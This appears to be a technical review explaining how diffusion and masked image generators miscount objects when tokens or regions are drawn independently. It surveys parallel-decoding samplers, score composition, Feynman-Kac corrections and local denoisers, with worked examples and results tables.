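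Suppose a prompt asks for five objects in a row of ten cells, and all 252 ways of placing them are equally likely. Each cell holds an object in half of the correct pictures, so a perfect network gives every hidden cell a 50% probability of holding one. If the sampler fills all ten cells at once, it draws one of 1,024 equally likely patterns, of which only 252 have five objects. The count is therefore right in 24.6% of pictures, off by one in 41%, and off by more in 34%.

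Each of the ten cells has an entropy of one bit, and the true joint distribution has an entropy of log₂ 252, or 7.98 bits. The total correlation is therefore 10 − 7.98 = 2.02 bits.

Filling one cell at a time removes the error. The first cell gets an object with probability 5/10. The second gets one with probability 4/9 if the first did, and 5/9 if it didn't. In general, the probability is the number of objects still to place divided by the number of cells still hidden. It drops to zero once five objects are in the picture, and rises to one when the number of hidden cells equals the number of objects still to place. Every picture then has exactly five objects, and each of the 252 arrangements is equally likely. However, this method needs ten passes through the network instead of one.

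The table includes two settings in between, worked out in the same way for a network with perfect marginals.

| Cells filled per step | Steps | Total correlation lost | Pictures with exactly five objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.02 bits | 24.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 1.59 bits | 41% |
| 2 | 5 | 0.71 bits | 72% |
| 1 | 10 | 0 bits | 100% |

Drawing even two cells at a time gets more than a quarter of the pictures wrong. Most of these errors come from the final pair. When two cells and one object remain, the case is the same as the original two-cell picture, and independent draws fail half the time.

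A sampler that reveals only the tokens it is most confident about does not necessarily avoid the problem, because tokens predicted with high confidence can still depend on each other. If the prompt asks for one object in a row of ten cells, and the object is equally likely to be in any of them, each cell is 90% likely to be empty. A rule that reveals all tokens with at least 80% confidence would fill the whole row at once, and if it picked the most likely value for each cell, it would draw no object.

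Kang and colleagues analysed the equivalent task for text, replacing exactly one randomly chosen item in a list. The total correlation never exceeds 1.44 bits, however long the list, and a one-step sampler succeeds about 37% of the time on long lists. Putting a list into random order is much harder, because each item must appear exactly once. The total correlation grows without limit, and the success rate falls towards zero for long lists even if the sampler draws only two items per step. At two items per step, the success rate for a ten-item list is 24.6%. The researchers then trained LLaDA 1.5, a masked diffusion language model, on these tasks, and its success rates followed the formulas.

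### Experiments on images

Masked image generators are more vulnerable to bad draws than continuous ones. *UNCAGE* (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a continuous sampler adjusts every pixel at every step, while a standard masked sampler never changes a token after revealing it. Researchers have therefore looked for a better order for revealing tokens.

The original MaskGIT order takes the most confident predictions first. Besnier and colleagues found that these tend to lie next to tokens that are already visible, so the sampler reveals tokens in clusters. Neighbouring tokens usually depend strongly on one another, so clusters are poorly suited to independent draws. Their alternative uses a Halton sequence, a fixed list of positions in which consecutive entries are far apart. It needs no retraining and improved the FID score (a comparison of the overall statistics of generated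 and real images) for images generated from class labels and from text prompts.

*Partition Generative Modeling* (2025) reports that FID keeps improving with more sampling steps under the Halton order, but not under the confidence order. The Halton result is expected if parallel drawing causes part of the error. The confidence result suggests that something else limits that order, because drawing fewer tokens per step should lose less information there too. FID does not measure object counts, so neither result shows that extra steps correct the number of apples. Spacing may also help less with counts than with petals, because cells at opposite ends of the ten-cell row depend on each other as much as neighbours do.

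Kang and colleagues tested several orders on prompts with more than one object, using Meissonic, a masked text-to-image model that makes pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels in 64 steps. Their own method uses the network's attention maps, which indicate how strongly each image token responds to each word. In the first 16 steps, when the overall structure forms, it favours tokens that respond to one object and its attributes but not to the other objects. GPT-4o rated how well each picture matched its prompt on a scale from 0 to 10. The last two columns give the ratings for two of the five groups of prompts.

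| Order of revealing tokens | Average of all groups | Two animals | Three similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.45 | 5.94 | 5.59 |
| Most confident first | 6.57 | 5.78 | 4.57 |
| Meissonic's default (confidence plus noise) | 6.99 | 6.18 | 5.03 |
| Halton | 7.27 | 6.65 | 5.35 |
| UNCAGE | 7.34 | 6.80 | 5.37 |

Ten people also compared the default with UNCAGE on some of the prompts, preferring UNCAGE in 48.4% of cases and the default in 26.6%, with ties in the rest. The network was the same in every condition, so the sampler alone accounts for these differences. With the default order, "a monkey and a frog" produced a green creature that mixed the two, while UNCAGE produced both animals.

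It is harder to say how much of the improvement comes from avoiding dependent draws. The Halton order ignores the prompt and only spreads the tokens out, yet it achieved about four fifths of UNCAGE's gain over the default, which favours the factorisation explanation. But a random order also scatters tokens, and it had the lowest average. It got the best rating for three similar subjects, where the confidence order did worst, but it also came last in that group on an automatic measure of image-text similarity. Changing the order affects both which tokens the sampler draws together and which parts of the picture it fixes first. Separating these effects would require testing the same order with different numbers of steps, which this experiment did not do.

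One failure seems unrelated to sampling. Given the prompt "a dog and a black apple", the model generated a black dog and an ordinary apple even with UNCAGE. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the training images, in which black dogs are more common than black apples.

### Drawing only independent tokens together

The clearest measurement of how much parallel drawing lowers accuracy comes from text. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* compared revealing one token per step with revealing two in Dream-7B, a masked language model with seven billion parameters. Average accuracy on one reasoning benchmark and two programming benchmarks fell from 51.8% to 38.2% with two. The model and the rule for choosing tokens were the same, so the drop comes from revealing tokens in pairs.

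The paper's remedy is a small extra network, DEMASK, that estimates the dependency between each pair of hidden tokens, meaning how much revealing one would change the probabilities of the other. The sampler then adds confident tokens to a group until the sum of their estimated dependencies reaches a limit. This method had an average accuracy of 53.3% and ran 1.9 times as fast as revealing one token per step.

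A similar rule would handle the ten-cell row correctly if the predictor were accurate. Revealing one cell moves the probability for every other cell from 50% to 44% or 56%, a change of 0.056. This exceeds the limit of 0.04 used in the experiments, so the sampler would fill one cell at a time.

*Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (Azangulov, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) presents PUNT, a method that checks directly for dependence between tokens and needs no additional training. PUNT draws a candidate value for every hidden token and ranks the tokens by confidence. It fills in half of the candidates, runs the network again and rejects any token in the other half whose probabilities have changed by more than a set amount. After several rounds with different halves, it reveals the tokens that were not rejected. The number of rounds grows only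 with the logarithm of the number of hidden tokens, so a thousand tokens need about ten rounds.

On IFEval, a test of following written instructions, PUNT's accuracy was up to 16% higher than that of other samplers, including one that revealed a single token at a time. Revealing one token at a time avoids the error that comes from drawing tokens in parallel, so some of PUNT's gain must come from something else, such as revealing tokens in a better order. PUNT tended to write headings first and fill in the paragraphs later. It did less well on short answers, where its repeated checks take up most of the time saved.

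Exact counts would be difficult for this test, which assumes that if revealing a group of tokens leaves a prediction unchanged, revealing any part of the group does too. In the ten-cell row, revealing one full cell and one empty cell leaves each remaining cell's chance of being full at 50% (4/8), so the test finds no dependence. Revealing only the full cell would have lowered that chance to 4/9. Azangulov and colleagues give evidence that the assumption roughly holds for language models, but a total that several objects share can violate it.

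Hersche and colleagues use a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters to write the tokens within each short block one after another, guided by the diffusion model's probabilities. In code generation, this doubled the speed and kept the original accuracy. The method restores dependencies within a block but still treats separate blocks as independent within a step. An image version could make neighbouring petals consistent, but it would not by itself coordinate apples at opposite ends of a table.

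### Giving all tokens a shared plan

Tokens can also become independent if they all receive the same additional information. In the ten-cell row, suppose the generator first picks one of the 252 arrangements at random and passes it to the network as an extra input. That input determines every cell, so the sampler can fill all ten at once without error. The extra input is a latent variable in the statistical sense, meaning a hidden quantity that influences many others (elsewhere, "latent" means a compressed image). The dependency between cells is now handled by the step that picks the arrangement, which has to get the count right.

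*Representation-based Masked Diffusion Model* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text. During training, an existing language encoder summarises each passage as a set of numbers, and a second network converts the summaries so that they look like Gaussian noise. The masked model learns to fill in hidden words using the converted summary as a guide. To generate new text, the sampler draws Gaussian noise once and uses it as the summary throughout. In a worked example, two hidden values both depend on the latent variable. Their correlation is 1/3 given only the visible context, and zero once the latent variable is also known.

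The table shows perplexity measured by GPT-2, an older language model. Lower values mean GPT-2 assigns the text a higher probability per token. In the control, the latent variable during training was random noise unrelated to the passage.

| Steps for 1,024 tokens | Standard masked model | With shared latent variable | Control with unrelated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 49.68 | 34.58 | 50.45 |
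| 128 | 84.89 | 52.06 | 81.41 |
| 16 | 213.44 | 126.58 | 176.86 |

At 16 steps the shared variable lowered perplexity by 41%, and the model generated text of the same quality about 3.6 times as fast. Restoring dependencies does not account for all of the gain. With 1,024 steps the sampler reveals about one token at a time, so little parallel error remains, yet the new model is still 30% better. It benefits from an encoder trained on far more text, which the standard model did not have. At 16 steps the control also achieved over two fifths of the improvement, which shared information can't explain. The passages were still poor. A language model judging their quality at 16 steps gave them 1.87 out of 10, compared with 1.73 for the standard model.

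Hu and colleagues also derive how much a latent variable z changes the total correlation:

reduction = Σ I(xᵢ; z | V) − I(x_S; z | V)

I is the mutual information, the number of bits that z provides about a value. The result can be negative, which means the extra information makes the tokens more dependent. A count in a prompt can have this effect. If separate coin tosses decide whether each of ten cells is full or empty, the cells are independent and one parallel step is exact. Requiring exactly five full cells creates the 2.02 bits of total correlation.

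A mixture distribution works similarly. The generator chooses one of several sets of marginals, then draws every token from that set. *Beyond Single Tokens* describes earlier work that used mixtures to let a distilled model produce correlated tokens. It also describes DiMO, a method that compresses a masked image generator into a single step. A one-step generator of discrete tokens can therefore represent dependencies between them if its draws share a source of randomness.

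### Comparison with autoregressive generators

An autoregressive image generator follows the chain rule and samples one token at a time, so sampling introduces no independence assumptions. But it needs one pass per token, and each prediction can use only the tokens earlier in a fixed order. *MaskGIT* presents masked models' ability to use context from every direction as an advantage.

The chain rule guarantees a correct joint distribution only if the network's conditional probabilities are correct. Suppose an autoregressive network fills the ten-cell row from left to right but has not learned to keep track of the count, so it gives every cell a 50% chance of containing an object, whatever came before. It then draws five objects 24.6% of the time, as often as the one-step masked sampler does. An autoregressive model that miscounts would therefore show that exact sampling is not enough. Even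 if an autoregressive model counted well, that alone would not show that diffusion models miscount because of factorisation, since the two kinds of model usually also differ in their training data, text encoder and image compression.

Hu and colleagues compare text models of similar scale, trained on the same collection of web text and tested on other collections. On Wikipedia articles, the autoregressive model had a perplexity of 25.75, the standard masked model 46.78 and the masked model with a shared latent variable 36.70. The figures for the masked models are upper limits, so the real gaps may be smaller. This kind of perplexity rates the prediction of each hidden token separately and involves no parallel drawing, so independent draws don't explain the difference. The standard masked model is worse at the predictions themselves, perhaps because it has to learn them for every possible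 set of visible tokens instead of for one fixed order.

For images, Kang and colleagues describe Meissonic, a masked model, as comparable to Stable Diffusion XL, a continuous diffusion model, and say that both kinds of generator have similar trouble with attribute binding. If parallel drawing were the main cause of such errors, Meissonic would probably be clearly worse, since it draws many tokens independently in each step and cannot revise them. The similarity is only weak evidence against parallel drawing as the main cause, because models of similar overall quality could still differ in how accurately they produce object counts.

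A comparison within one model avoids most of these problems. The same masked image generator could produce each picture with one token per step and then with many, using the same prompts and the same order, as in the Dream-7B experiment on text. Any improvement in counts or positions with one token per step would measure the error that parallel drawing adds, and the remaining errors would have to come from the network's predictions. In Stable Diffusion, FLUX and other continuous models, sampling error already shrinks with ordinary small steps, so a factorised distribution is more likely to be found in the network's predictions than in the sampling.

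## Combining concepts by multiplying their distributions

Some methods deliberately factorise the distribution. They divide a prompt such as "a couch and a framed painting" into separate concepts, run the denoiser once for each, and add the scores, which multiplies the concepts' distributions. When the concepts affect separate parts of a picture, these methods can place more objects in a scene than any training image contained. When they affect the same parts, the sampler generally produces the wrong distribution even if each score is exact, and correcting this error can make a trained model's output worse.

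### Deriving the formula from Bayes' rule

The method goes back to *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022). Text-to-image systems of the time, such as DALL-E 2, compressed the prompt into a fixed-length list of numbers, which may be too short for a long description. Giving the denoiser one short piece of the prompt at a time avoids that limit.

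To draw concepts A and B together, the sampler needs the probability of an image x given both. Bayes' rule gives, up to a constant factor,

P(x | A, B) ∝ P(x) × P(A, B | x)

The derivation then assumes that P(A, B | x) equals P(A | x) × P(B | x). Applying Bayes' rule again replaces P(A | x) with P(x | A) / P(x), and likewise for B:

P(x | A, B) ∝ P(x | A) × P(x | B) / P(x)

Taking logarithms and gradients turns this into a rule for scores:

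score(A and B) = score(A) + score(B) − score(no condition)

Without the subtraction, the sampler would double-count whatever all images have in common. Liu and colleagues also give each concept an adjustable weight. With one concept, the rule reduces to classifier-free guidance.

Multiplying the distributions assumes that the concepts are independent given the image. If you can already see the image, learning that it contains a couch gives you no new information about whether it contains a painting. Couches and paintings can still be correlated in the training images. The assumption is usually safe for a clean image, because the image determines which objects it contains.

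Multiplying the distributions can fail badly when the image is noisy. In the two-cell picture with exactly one object, the noisy values used earlier gave a 31% chance that the object is on the left and a 69% chance that it is on the right. Multiplying these gives a 21% chance that both cells hold an object, but the true chance is zero. *CFGComposer* (2026), which generates motion from audio and text, adds a correction term for the kind of dependence that multiplying ignores. Trained models add another error. *Diffusion Models Do Not Implicitly Learn Conditional Independence* found that they often link attributes that are independent in the training data.

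Liu and colleagues tested the method on CLEVR, a dataset of computer-rendered scenes of simple solid shapes. Each of their 30,000 training images contained one to five objects, but its label gave the position of only one. They then generated images by combining up to three positions, and a classifier checked 5,000 images per setting. The objects were all in the right place in 86.4% of images for one position, 59.2% for two and 31.4% for three. The best rival method scored 70.5%, 28.2% and 7.3%.

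The method clearly outperformed its rivals, but the objects still interfered with one another. All three positions were right less often than the 64.5% expected if each succeeded independently 86.4% of the time. Interference was worse for relations such as "left of", where accuracy fell from 60.4% for one relation to 2.8% for three, compared with the 22% expected under independence. With ordinary text prompts, the method turned "a bear in a red forest" into a red bear. It also failed to combine two descriptions of a single object, such as the fur of a dog with the shape of a sofa.

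### Choosing what to subtract

Arwen Bradley, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple show in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that the unconditional score is not always the right one to subtract.

The two-cell picture is again the smallest case. Let A be "object on the left" and B "object on the right". At any noise level, the distribution for A is a bell curve around the picture (1, 0), and B's is a bell curve around (0, 1). The unconditional distribution is an equal mixture of the two. Multiplying A's distribution by B's and dividing by this mixture gives a distribution that peaks at (½, ½), a half-strength object in each cell. Dividing instead by the distribution for an empty background, a bell curve around (0, 0), gives a bell curve around (1, 1), a picture with both objects.

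Bradley and colleagues calculate the most likely picture that treats all n positions alike. With the unconditional distribution as the background, as in the Bayes version, this picture has the value 1/n at each position. With the empty background, the value is 1. For nine positions, the Bayes version therefore puts a ninth of an object in each, which is close to an empty picture.

No training picture has objects on both the left and the right, so the clean distribution P(x | A) is zero for every picture with two objects, and so is the product. The derivation went wrong by conditioning on both A and B, which never occur together in the training distribution, so Bayes' rule cannot be used to derive a distribution over pictures with both.

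### Projective composition and Factorized Conditionals

Bradley and colleagues therefore define successful composition without Bayes' rule. They pair each concept with a function that extracts the relevant aspect of a picture, such as its style or the pixels around one position. A distribution is a projective composition if, for every concept, the extracted aspect has the same distribution as in that concept's own model. A picture can then be correct even if none of the separate models could have produced it. Several distributions may satisfy the definition, because it doesn't constrain how the aspects depend on one another, and it's also possible that none does.

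Adding scores produces a projective composition under a condition called Factorized Conditionals. The pixels must divide into separate regions, M₁ for the first concept, M₂ for the second and so on, with M_b for whatever is left. Each concept's distribution must match the background everywhere outside its own region, and its region must be independent of the rest:

P₁(x) = P₁(pixels in M₁) × P_b(all other pixels)

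The regions must also be independent of one another in the background distribution. When the concepts are multiplied and the surplus backgrounds divided out, most factors cancel and leave

P(x) = P_b(pixels in M_b) × P₁(pixels in M₁) × P₂(pixels in M₂) × …

Noise preserves this structure because it affects each pixel independently. An ordinary sampler with exact scores therefore draws from the correct distribution without needing the regions' locations as input.

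The result is a factorised distribution over regions. It can place five objects in five given positions, but it cannot make their colours match or make one cast a shadow on another. Whoever writes the list of positions must also choose the number of objects, because the distribution does not determine it.

The CLEVR experiments of Bradley and colleagues closely match this theory. When they trained on images of single objects and subtracted the score for an empty background, the sampler placed several objects correctly in one scene, although no training image had more than one. Quality declined as the number of objects approached nine, probably because shadows and overlaps make the regions depend on each other. When they kept the same single-object distributions but subtracted the unconditional score, composition failed entirely, and the sampler often produced no objects.

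Subtracting the unconditional score worked much better when the training images contained one to five objects, the setup Liu and colleagues had used. The method could then produce more than five objects, though with visible flaws at high numbers. In a crowded scene, fixing one object's position barely affects where the others are likely to be, so the unconditional distribution resembles an independent background. Bradley and colleagues calculate the difference between the two distributions for n positions that each hold an object independently with probability q. The mean squared relative difference is (1 − q)/(nq), which at q = 0.3 is 0.26 for nine positions and 0.026 for ninety.

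A limit of five objects makes the positions depend on each other, because if five are full, the rest must be empty. The trained model had not learned this limit exactly and sometimes drew six objects even without composition. This is direct but limited evidence for the factorisation hypothesis, as it rests on a few sample images. It also helps explain why composition produced more than five objects, since a model that had learned the limit perfectly would have given scenes with six objects a probability of zero.

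The regions can also be colour channels instead of areas of the picture. In CLEVR images, yellow objects differ from the grey background mainly in the blue channel. The theory predicts that yellow will combine with colours whose blue channel resembles the background's. In the experiments, yellow combined with blue, cyan and magenta objects but not with red, green, brown or grey ones. With Stable Diffusion XL, "photo of a dog" combined well with "photo, with red hat". Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse", which both determine the animal, gave strange results.

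Bradley and colleagues prove that the product of the clean distributions is still a projective composition when concepts separate only in a more abstract set of features. But their guarantee that an ordinary sampler reaches it covers only features that are a rotation or reflection of the pixel values.

### Why adding scores fails at intermediate noise

The sampler needs the score of the product distribution after noise has been added to it, but adding the concepts' scores gives the score of a different distribution, the product of the individually noised ones. *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (Du, Durkan and colleagues, 2023) showed this difference, and *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) makes the same point about averaging the scores of several models. The two distributions match once the noise is gone, but by then the sampler has taken its earlier steps in the wrong directions.

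Soiffer, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, give a case simple enough to calculate in full. Two concepts are bell curves centred on zero, with variances 0.1 and 10, and each has a weight of ½ in the product. When bell curves are multiplied, the reciprocals of their variances add up according to their weights:

½ × 1/0.1 + ½ × 1/10 = 5.05

The correct variance is therefore 1/5.05, or about 0.198.

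Now add noise at σ = 1, which increases every variance by 1. The correct distribution has a variance of 1.198, so its score is −x/1.198, or −0.83x. The two concepts have variances of 1.1 and 11, and the weighted sum of their scores is

−½ × (1/1.1 + 1/11) × x = −0.5x

This pulls the sample towards zero too weakly. Over a whole run of a deterministic sampler, the distance from zero shrinks in proportion to

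((0.1 + σ²) × (10 + σ²))^¼

At σ = 0 the variance is √(0.1 × 10) = 1, about five times too large, so the strict concept, which allows only a narrow range of values, has lost much of its influence. With variances of 0.01 and 100, it would be fifty times too large.

The calculation uses exact scores and infinitely small steps, so neither better training nor a finer schedule would help. The same calculation for a sampler that adds fresh noise gives about 0.47, which is closer but still more than twice the correct value. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) note in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* that ordinary guidance also does not sample from the distribution its formula describes, except in special cases.

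### Correcting the sampler

Du and colleagues attributed the problem to the sampler, not the model. They still add the scores, but they take extra random steps at each noise level using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods whose samples gradually converge to a chosen distribution. The image then follows the product of the noisy distributions at each level down to zero noise, where that product is the intended distribution. In a two-dimensional test, an ordinary sampler given the same amount of computation was still far less accurate.

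On CLEVR, the most accurate version of this method raised the share of images with all five cubes in the right place from 51.0% to 72.7%. But it raised the share for a single cube by almost as much, from 71.0% to 91.6%, and drawing one cube doesn't involve combining concepts. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better sampling in general. The extra sampling steps can make generation five times slower, and this version also needs a special kind of model that doubles memory use and computation.

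Skreta and colleagues proposed a cheaper correction. It generates several candidate images at once and gives each a weight that changes as the noise falls. From time to time the sampler copies candidates with high weights and discards those with low ones. For two concepts and a background, the change in the logarithm of a candidate's weight works out as

variance of the fresh noise × sum over pixels of (score(A) − score) × (score(B) − score)

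The ordinary sampler already provides all the scores in this expression. With exact scores, small steps and enough candidates, the weighted images follow the correct distribution.

Under Factorized Conditionals, A and B change the score at different pixels. One of the two differences is therefore zero at every pixel, so the weights never change. Soiffer and colleagues prove this for any number of concepts. The ordinary sampler is already right, so the correction changes nothing.

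Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend the method from products to arbitrary functions of several models, and test it on bell curves and handwritten digits. Kim, Ahn and Chertkov (2026), in *Selecting Stable Sampling Dynamics for Compositional Diffusion*, address the risk that a few candidates take nearly all the weight. They derive a setting that, under stated conditions, limits how fast the weights can grow, although other settings sometimes gave better samples. The setting depends on the sum of the exponents in the product. For A times B divided by a background, that sum is 1, and the setting is the one Skreta and colleagues already used.

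### Sampling error and score estimation error

All these corrections assume the scores are right. Soiffer and colleagues bound the total error of a combined picture by the sum of two errors. Sampling error is the distance between the generated images and the product of the learned distributions. Score estimation error is the distance between that product and the product of the true distributions. Feynman-Kac correction reduces only the sampling error.

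The main experiment uses two-dimensional Gaussian distributions. Concept A has variances of 10 and 1 along the two axes, and concept B has 1 and 10. The background distribution determines both whether the concepts factorise and how well the training samples cover their product. With a background of variance 10 on both axes, the product has variance 1 on both, so it lies where all the training distributions have plenty of samples. With a background of variance 1, the product has variance 10 on both axes. Its typical points are then about three standard deviations from the centre on at least one axis of every training distribution, where there are few training samples.

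Backgrounds of variance 20 and 1.1 give similar targets without the exact factorisation. The table shows the sliced Wasserstein distance between the samples and the target, which is roughly how far the sample points would have to move to match it. The trained network learned from 10,000 samples, and each figure is an average over 30 runs.

| Concepts and target | Trained, 1 candidate | Trained, 16 | Trained, 256 | Exact scores, 1 candidate | Exact scores, 256 |
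|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, familiar | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Not factorised, familiar | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Factorised, unfamiliar | 0.39 | 1.97 | 2.82 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Not factorised, unfamiliar | 0.85 | 2.01 | 2.83 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

With one candidate there is no correction. For familiar targets, the correction helped slightly where the concepts did not factorise and made little difference where they did. For unfamiliar targets, it made the trained network's results much worse, and adding candidates made them worse still. With exact scores, the same correction reduced the error from 0.64 to 0.08, so the worse results came from errors in the network's scores.

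The formula for the weights suggests that errors in the learned scores cause this. The weights should stay constant when the concepts factorise, but these errors make them vary, so the sampler selects candidates according to the errors. Both brackets in the formula subtract the same background score, so any error in that score adds its own square, which is never negative. This can favour the candidates for which the network is most wrong.

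Which of the two kinds of error is larger varies from case to case. In the last row, most of the uncorrected error of 0.85 was also present with exact scores, so sampling error was larger until the correction began to amplify the network's mistakes. In the factorised, unfamiliar case, training a separate network for each distribution, instead of sharing one between concepts, raised the uncorrected error from 0.39 to 0.76.

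Correction was less harmful in a second test, where each distribution was a mixture of several bell curves. For a familiar target, 256 candidates cut the error from 1.17 to 0.14. For an unfamiliar one, the error fell from 3.96 with one candidate to 2.17 with 16, then rose to 2.67 with 256, which was still better than no correction but far from accurate.

### Couches, paintings and coffee tables

Soiffer and colleagues also trained a model on pictures of rooms they had generated with a version of FLUX. A couch and a framed painting roughly factorise, since one stands on the floor and the other hangs on the wall, but a couch and a coffee table must share the floor. In the version where the combinations were familiar, nearly half the training pictures for each concept showed both objects. The ordinary sampler usually combined the couch and the painting correctly but sometimes left one out. It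 often failed to combine the couch and the table, or warped them. With 16 candidates, the objects in each pair appeared together.

In the unfamiliar version, images often showed a couch or a painting alone, and never showed a couch and a table together. Correction did not help and tended to warp the objects more. Soiffer and colleagues present this as a failure to reach the target, which consists almost entirely of rooms with both objects.

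The reported proportions imply a different target. Empty rooms made up 95% of the background distribution, rooms with only a couch made up 95% of the couch distribution, and rooms with only the other object made up 95% of the third. In each distribution, the other three kinds of room shared the remaining 5% equally. Multiplying the two concept distributions and dividing by the background gives about 50% rooms with only the couch, 50% with only the other object, and less than 1% with both. Single objects are therefore mostly the correct output, and only the warping is clearly a failure of the model. The bell curves provide stronger evidence about unfamiliar targets.

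### The conjecture about inference-time methods

Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that, in some realistic settings, no generation-time technique can efficiently produce the target distribution from an ordinary conditional diffusion model. They suggest changing the training or architecture instead, for example by using models that represent objects separately. The conjecture is plausible where the scores are wrong, because a sampler has no other information about the target. However, their proofs cover how exact scores combine, not what can be recovered from inaccurate ones, and their experiments test only one family of corrections.

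The CLEVR scenes also show that a target unlike the training images does not by itself cause failure. Bradley and colleagues trained models only on pictures of single objects, yet adding the models' scores produced pictures of several objects without any correction. A possible reason is that an image network can predict each region mainly from nearby pixels, which may resemble those in the training images even when the whole scene does not.

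## Predictions that depend only on nearby pixels and conditions

A single denoiser can also factorise the distribution by predicting each part of an image only from nearby pixels. This locality helps explain how diffusion models produce new images. If each part also depends only on the conditions that concern it, a model can draw more objects than any training image contained. In the main experiments on this, the models that failed did not factorise the distribution enough.

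### Local scores and patch mosaics

A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible training error could only copy its training images. The training set is a finite list, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is a weighted average of everything on it:

D(x) = Σ wₙ × (training image n)

wₙ ∝ exp(−(squared distance from x to image n) / 2σ²)

As the noise falls, the nearest training image gains weight. The sampler moves towards that image, which increases its weight further, until the picture is a copy of it. Real models produce new pictures, so their denoisers must deviate from this formula.

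*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) traces the deviation to the design of convolutional networks, which compute each output from a window of neighbouring pixels. The paper derives the best possible denoiser under this restriction. Each pixel has its own weights, which depend only on how well the window around it matches the training images, so the resulting score is local. With a one-cell window, the denoiser for the two-cell picture is the faulty one from the earlier example, which gave the cells a 69% and an 83% chance of holding an object when only one of them should.

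Distant windows can match different training images, so the finished picture is a mosaic of patches from those images. Kamb and Ganguli's simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact denoiser can only reproduce these two. A local score with a 3-by-3-pixel window produces a huge variety of black-and-white patterns in which each pixel has the majority colour of its window.

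Convolutional networks also apply the same weights everywhere, so a patch from one place in a training image can reappear in a different place in a generated image. With this property included, the theory predicted the individual images that trained networks generated from a given starting noise. The median r², where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.9 or higher on four datasets of small images. Kamb and Ganguli fitted only the size of the window, which shrank as the noise decreased.

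In the last part of the process, the window was less than about five pixels wide. Kamb and Ganguli attribute garments with too many limbs, such as trousers with three legs, to this narrow window. These errors appeared both in their theory and in the trained networks. Parts of the garment more than a few pixels apart develop without information about how many legs there already are. This is a case of a factorised distribution causing a wrong count, although the legs are parts of one object.

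Many diffusion models also have attention layers, which let any part of the picture influence any other. For one such network, the unmodified local theory still predicted the outputs with a median r² of 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact denoiser. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the theory predicted.

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found local behaviour without assuming a convolutional network. They compared four denoisers trained on 32 by 32 pixel photographs, including two transformers, which rely on attention. All four deviated from the exact denoiser in similar ways, mainly at intermediate noise levels. They then measured how sensitive the prediction at one pixel was to each input pixel. In the network they examined most closely, half of the sensitivity lay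 within 13 by 13 pixels at noise level σ = 30, and within 3 by 3 pixels at σ = 0.03.

Niedoba and colleagues also built a denoiser without a neural network, by averaging patch predictions calculated directly from the training images. Its pictures had much the same structure as those of the trained networks, but small errors accumulated into visible flaws. Local prediction therefore accounts for much, but not all, of what the networks do. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) later derived these patch denoisers as a special case of a more general formula.

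The cause of the locality is in dispute. *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to the training images rather than the network. If neighbouring pixels carry most of the useful information, even a network with access to the whole picture would learn to rely on them. Training the same network on different images would then change which pixels it relies on.

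### Local conditional scores

Most of this work concerned models with no condition or only a class label. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, extended it to models that receive several conditions at once, such as a list of object locations. In a local conditional score, the value at pixel i depends on a limited set of pixels Nᵢ and a limited set of conditions Lᵢ:

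score at pixel i = ∂/∂xᵢ log P(pixels in Nᵢ | conditions in Lᵢ)

If the input lists three locations, for example, the prediction for a pixel near the first should depend on that location but not on the other two. The sets of pixels and conditions that a prediction depends on can change with the noise level, and despite the name, their members do not have to be close together.

The second definition describes the distribution instead of its score. *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* had defined correct composition for several separate distributions, and Bradley applies the idea to one conditional model. Every possible condition j has its own region of pixels Mⱼ, and the regions do not overlap. The model is a conditional projective composition if, for any set C of active conditions,

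P(x | C) = P(pixels outside the active regions | no condition) × ∏ P(pixels in Mⱼ | condition j), over every j in C

Each condition therefore determines what happens in its own region and has no effect elsewhere.

Bradley's lemma states that the two definitions are equivalent for a particular choice of sets. A distribution is a conditional projective composition with regions M₁, M₂ and so on if and only if its score is a local conditional score with

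- Nᵢ = Mⱼ and Lᵢ = {j}, for a pixel i in region Mⱼ when condition j is active
- Nᵢ = Mⱼ and Lᵢ empty, for a pixel i in region Mⱼ when condition j is inactive
- Nᵢ = the background and Lᵢ empty, for a pixel i outside every region

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of the distribution. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per region, and differentiating with respect to a pixel in Mⱼ leaves only the term for Mⱼ. This holds at every noise level because adding noise preserves the product. The proof also requires the regions to be independent of one another and of the background when no condition is active, which the written definition does not state.

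Conversely, suppose the score at pixel i does not depend on any pixel k in another region. The mixed second derivative of log P with respect to i and k is then zero. If this holds for every such pair, log P is a sum of separate functions, one per region, and taking the exponential makes P a product with one factor per region. Each factor depends on only one condition because the score in its region does.

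The two-cell picture shows why this allows new combinations. Let the possible conditions be "object on the left" and "object on the right", and suppose that every training picture has exactly one object. A local conditional score in a cell whose condition is active is

(1 − x_cell) / σ²

which pulls the cell towards holding an object, whatever is in the other cell. With both conditions active, both cells fill up, which never happened in training.

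Real scenes meet the definition only approximately because of shadows and overlaps, so Bradley also proves a weaker version. The error from using local conditional scores is at most the sum, over all regions, of the largest amount by which each region can still depend on the rest of the scene once its own condition is known.

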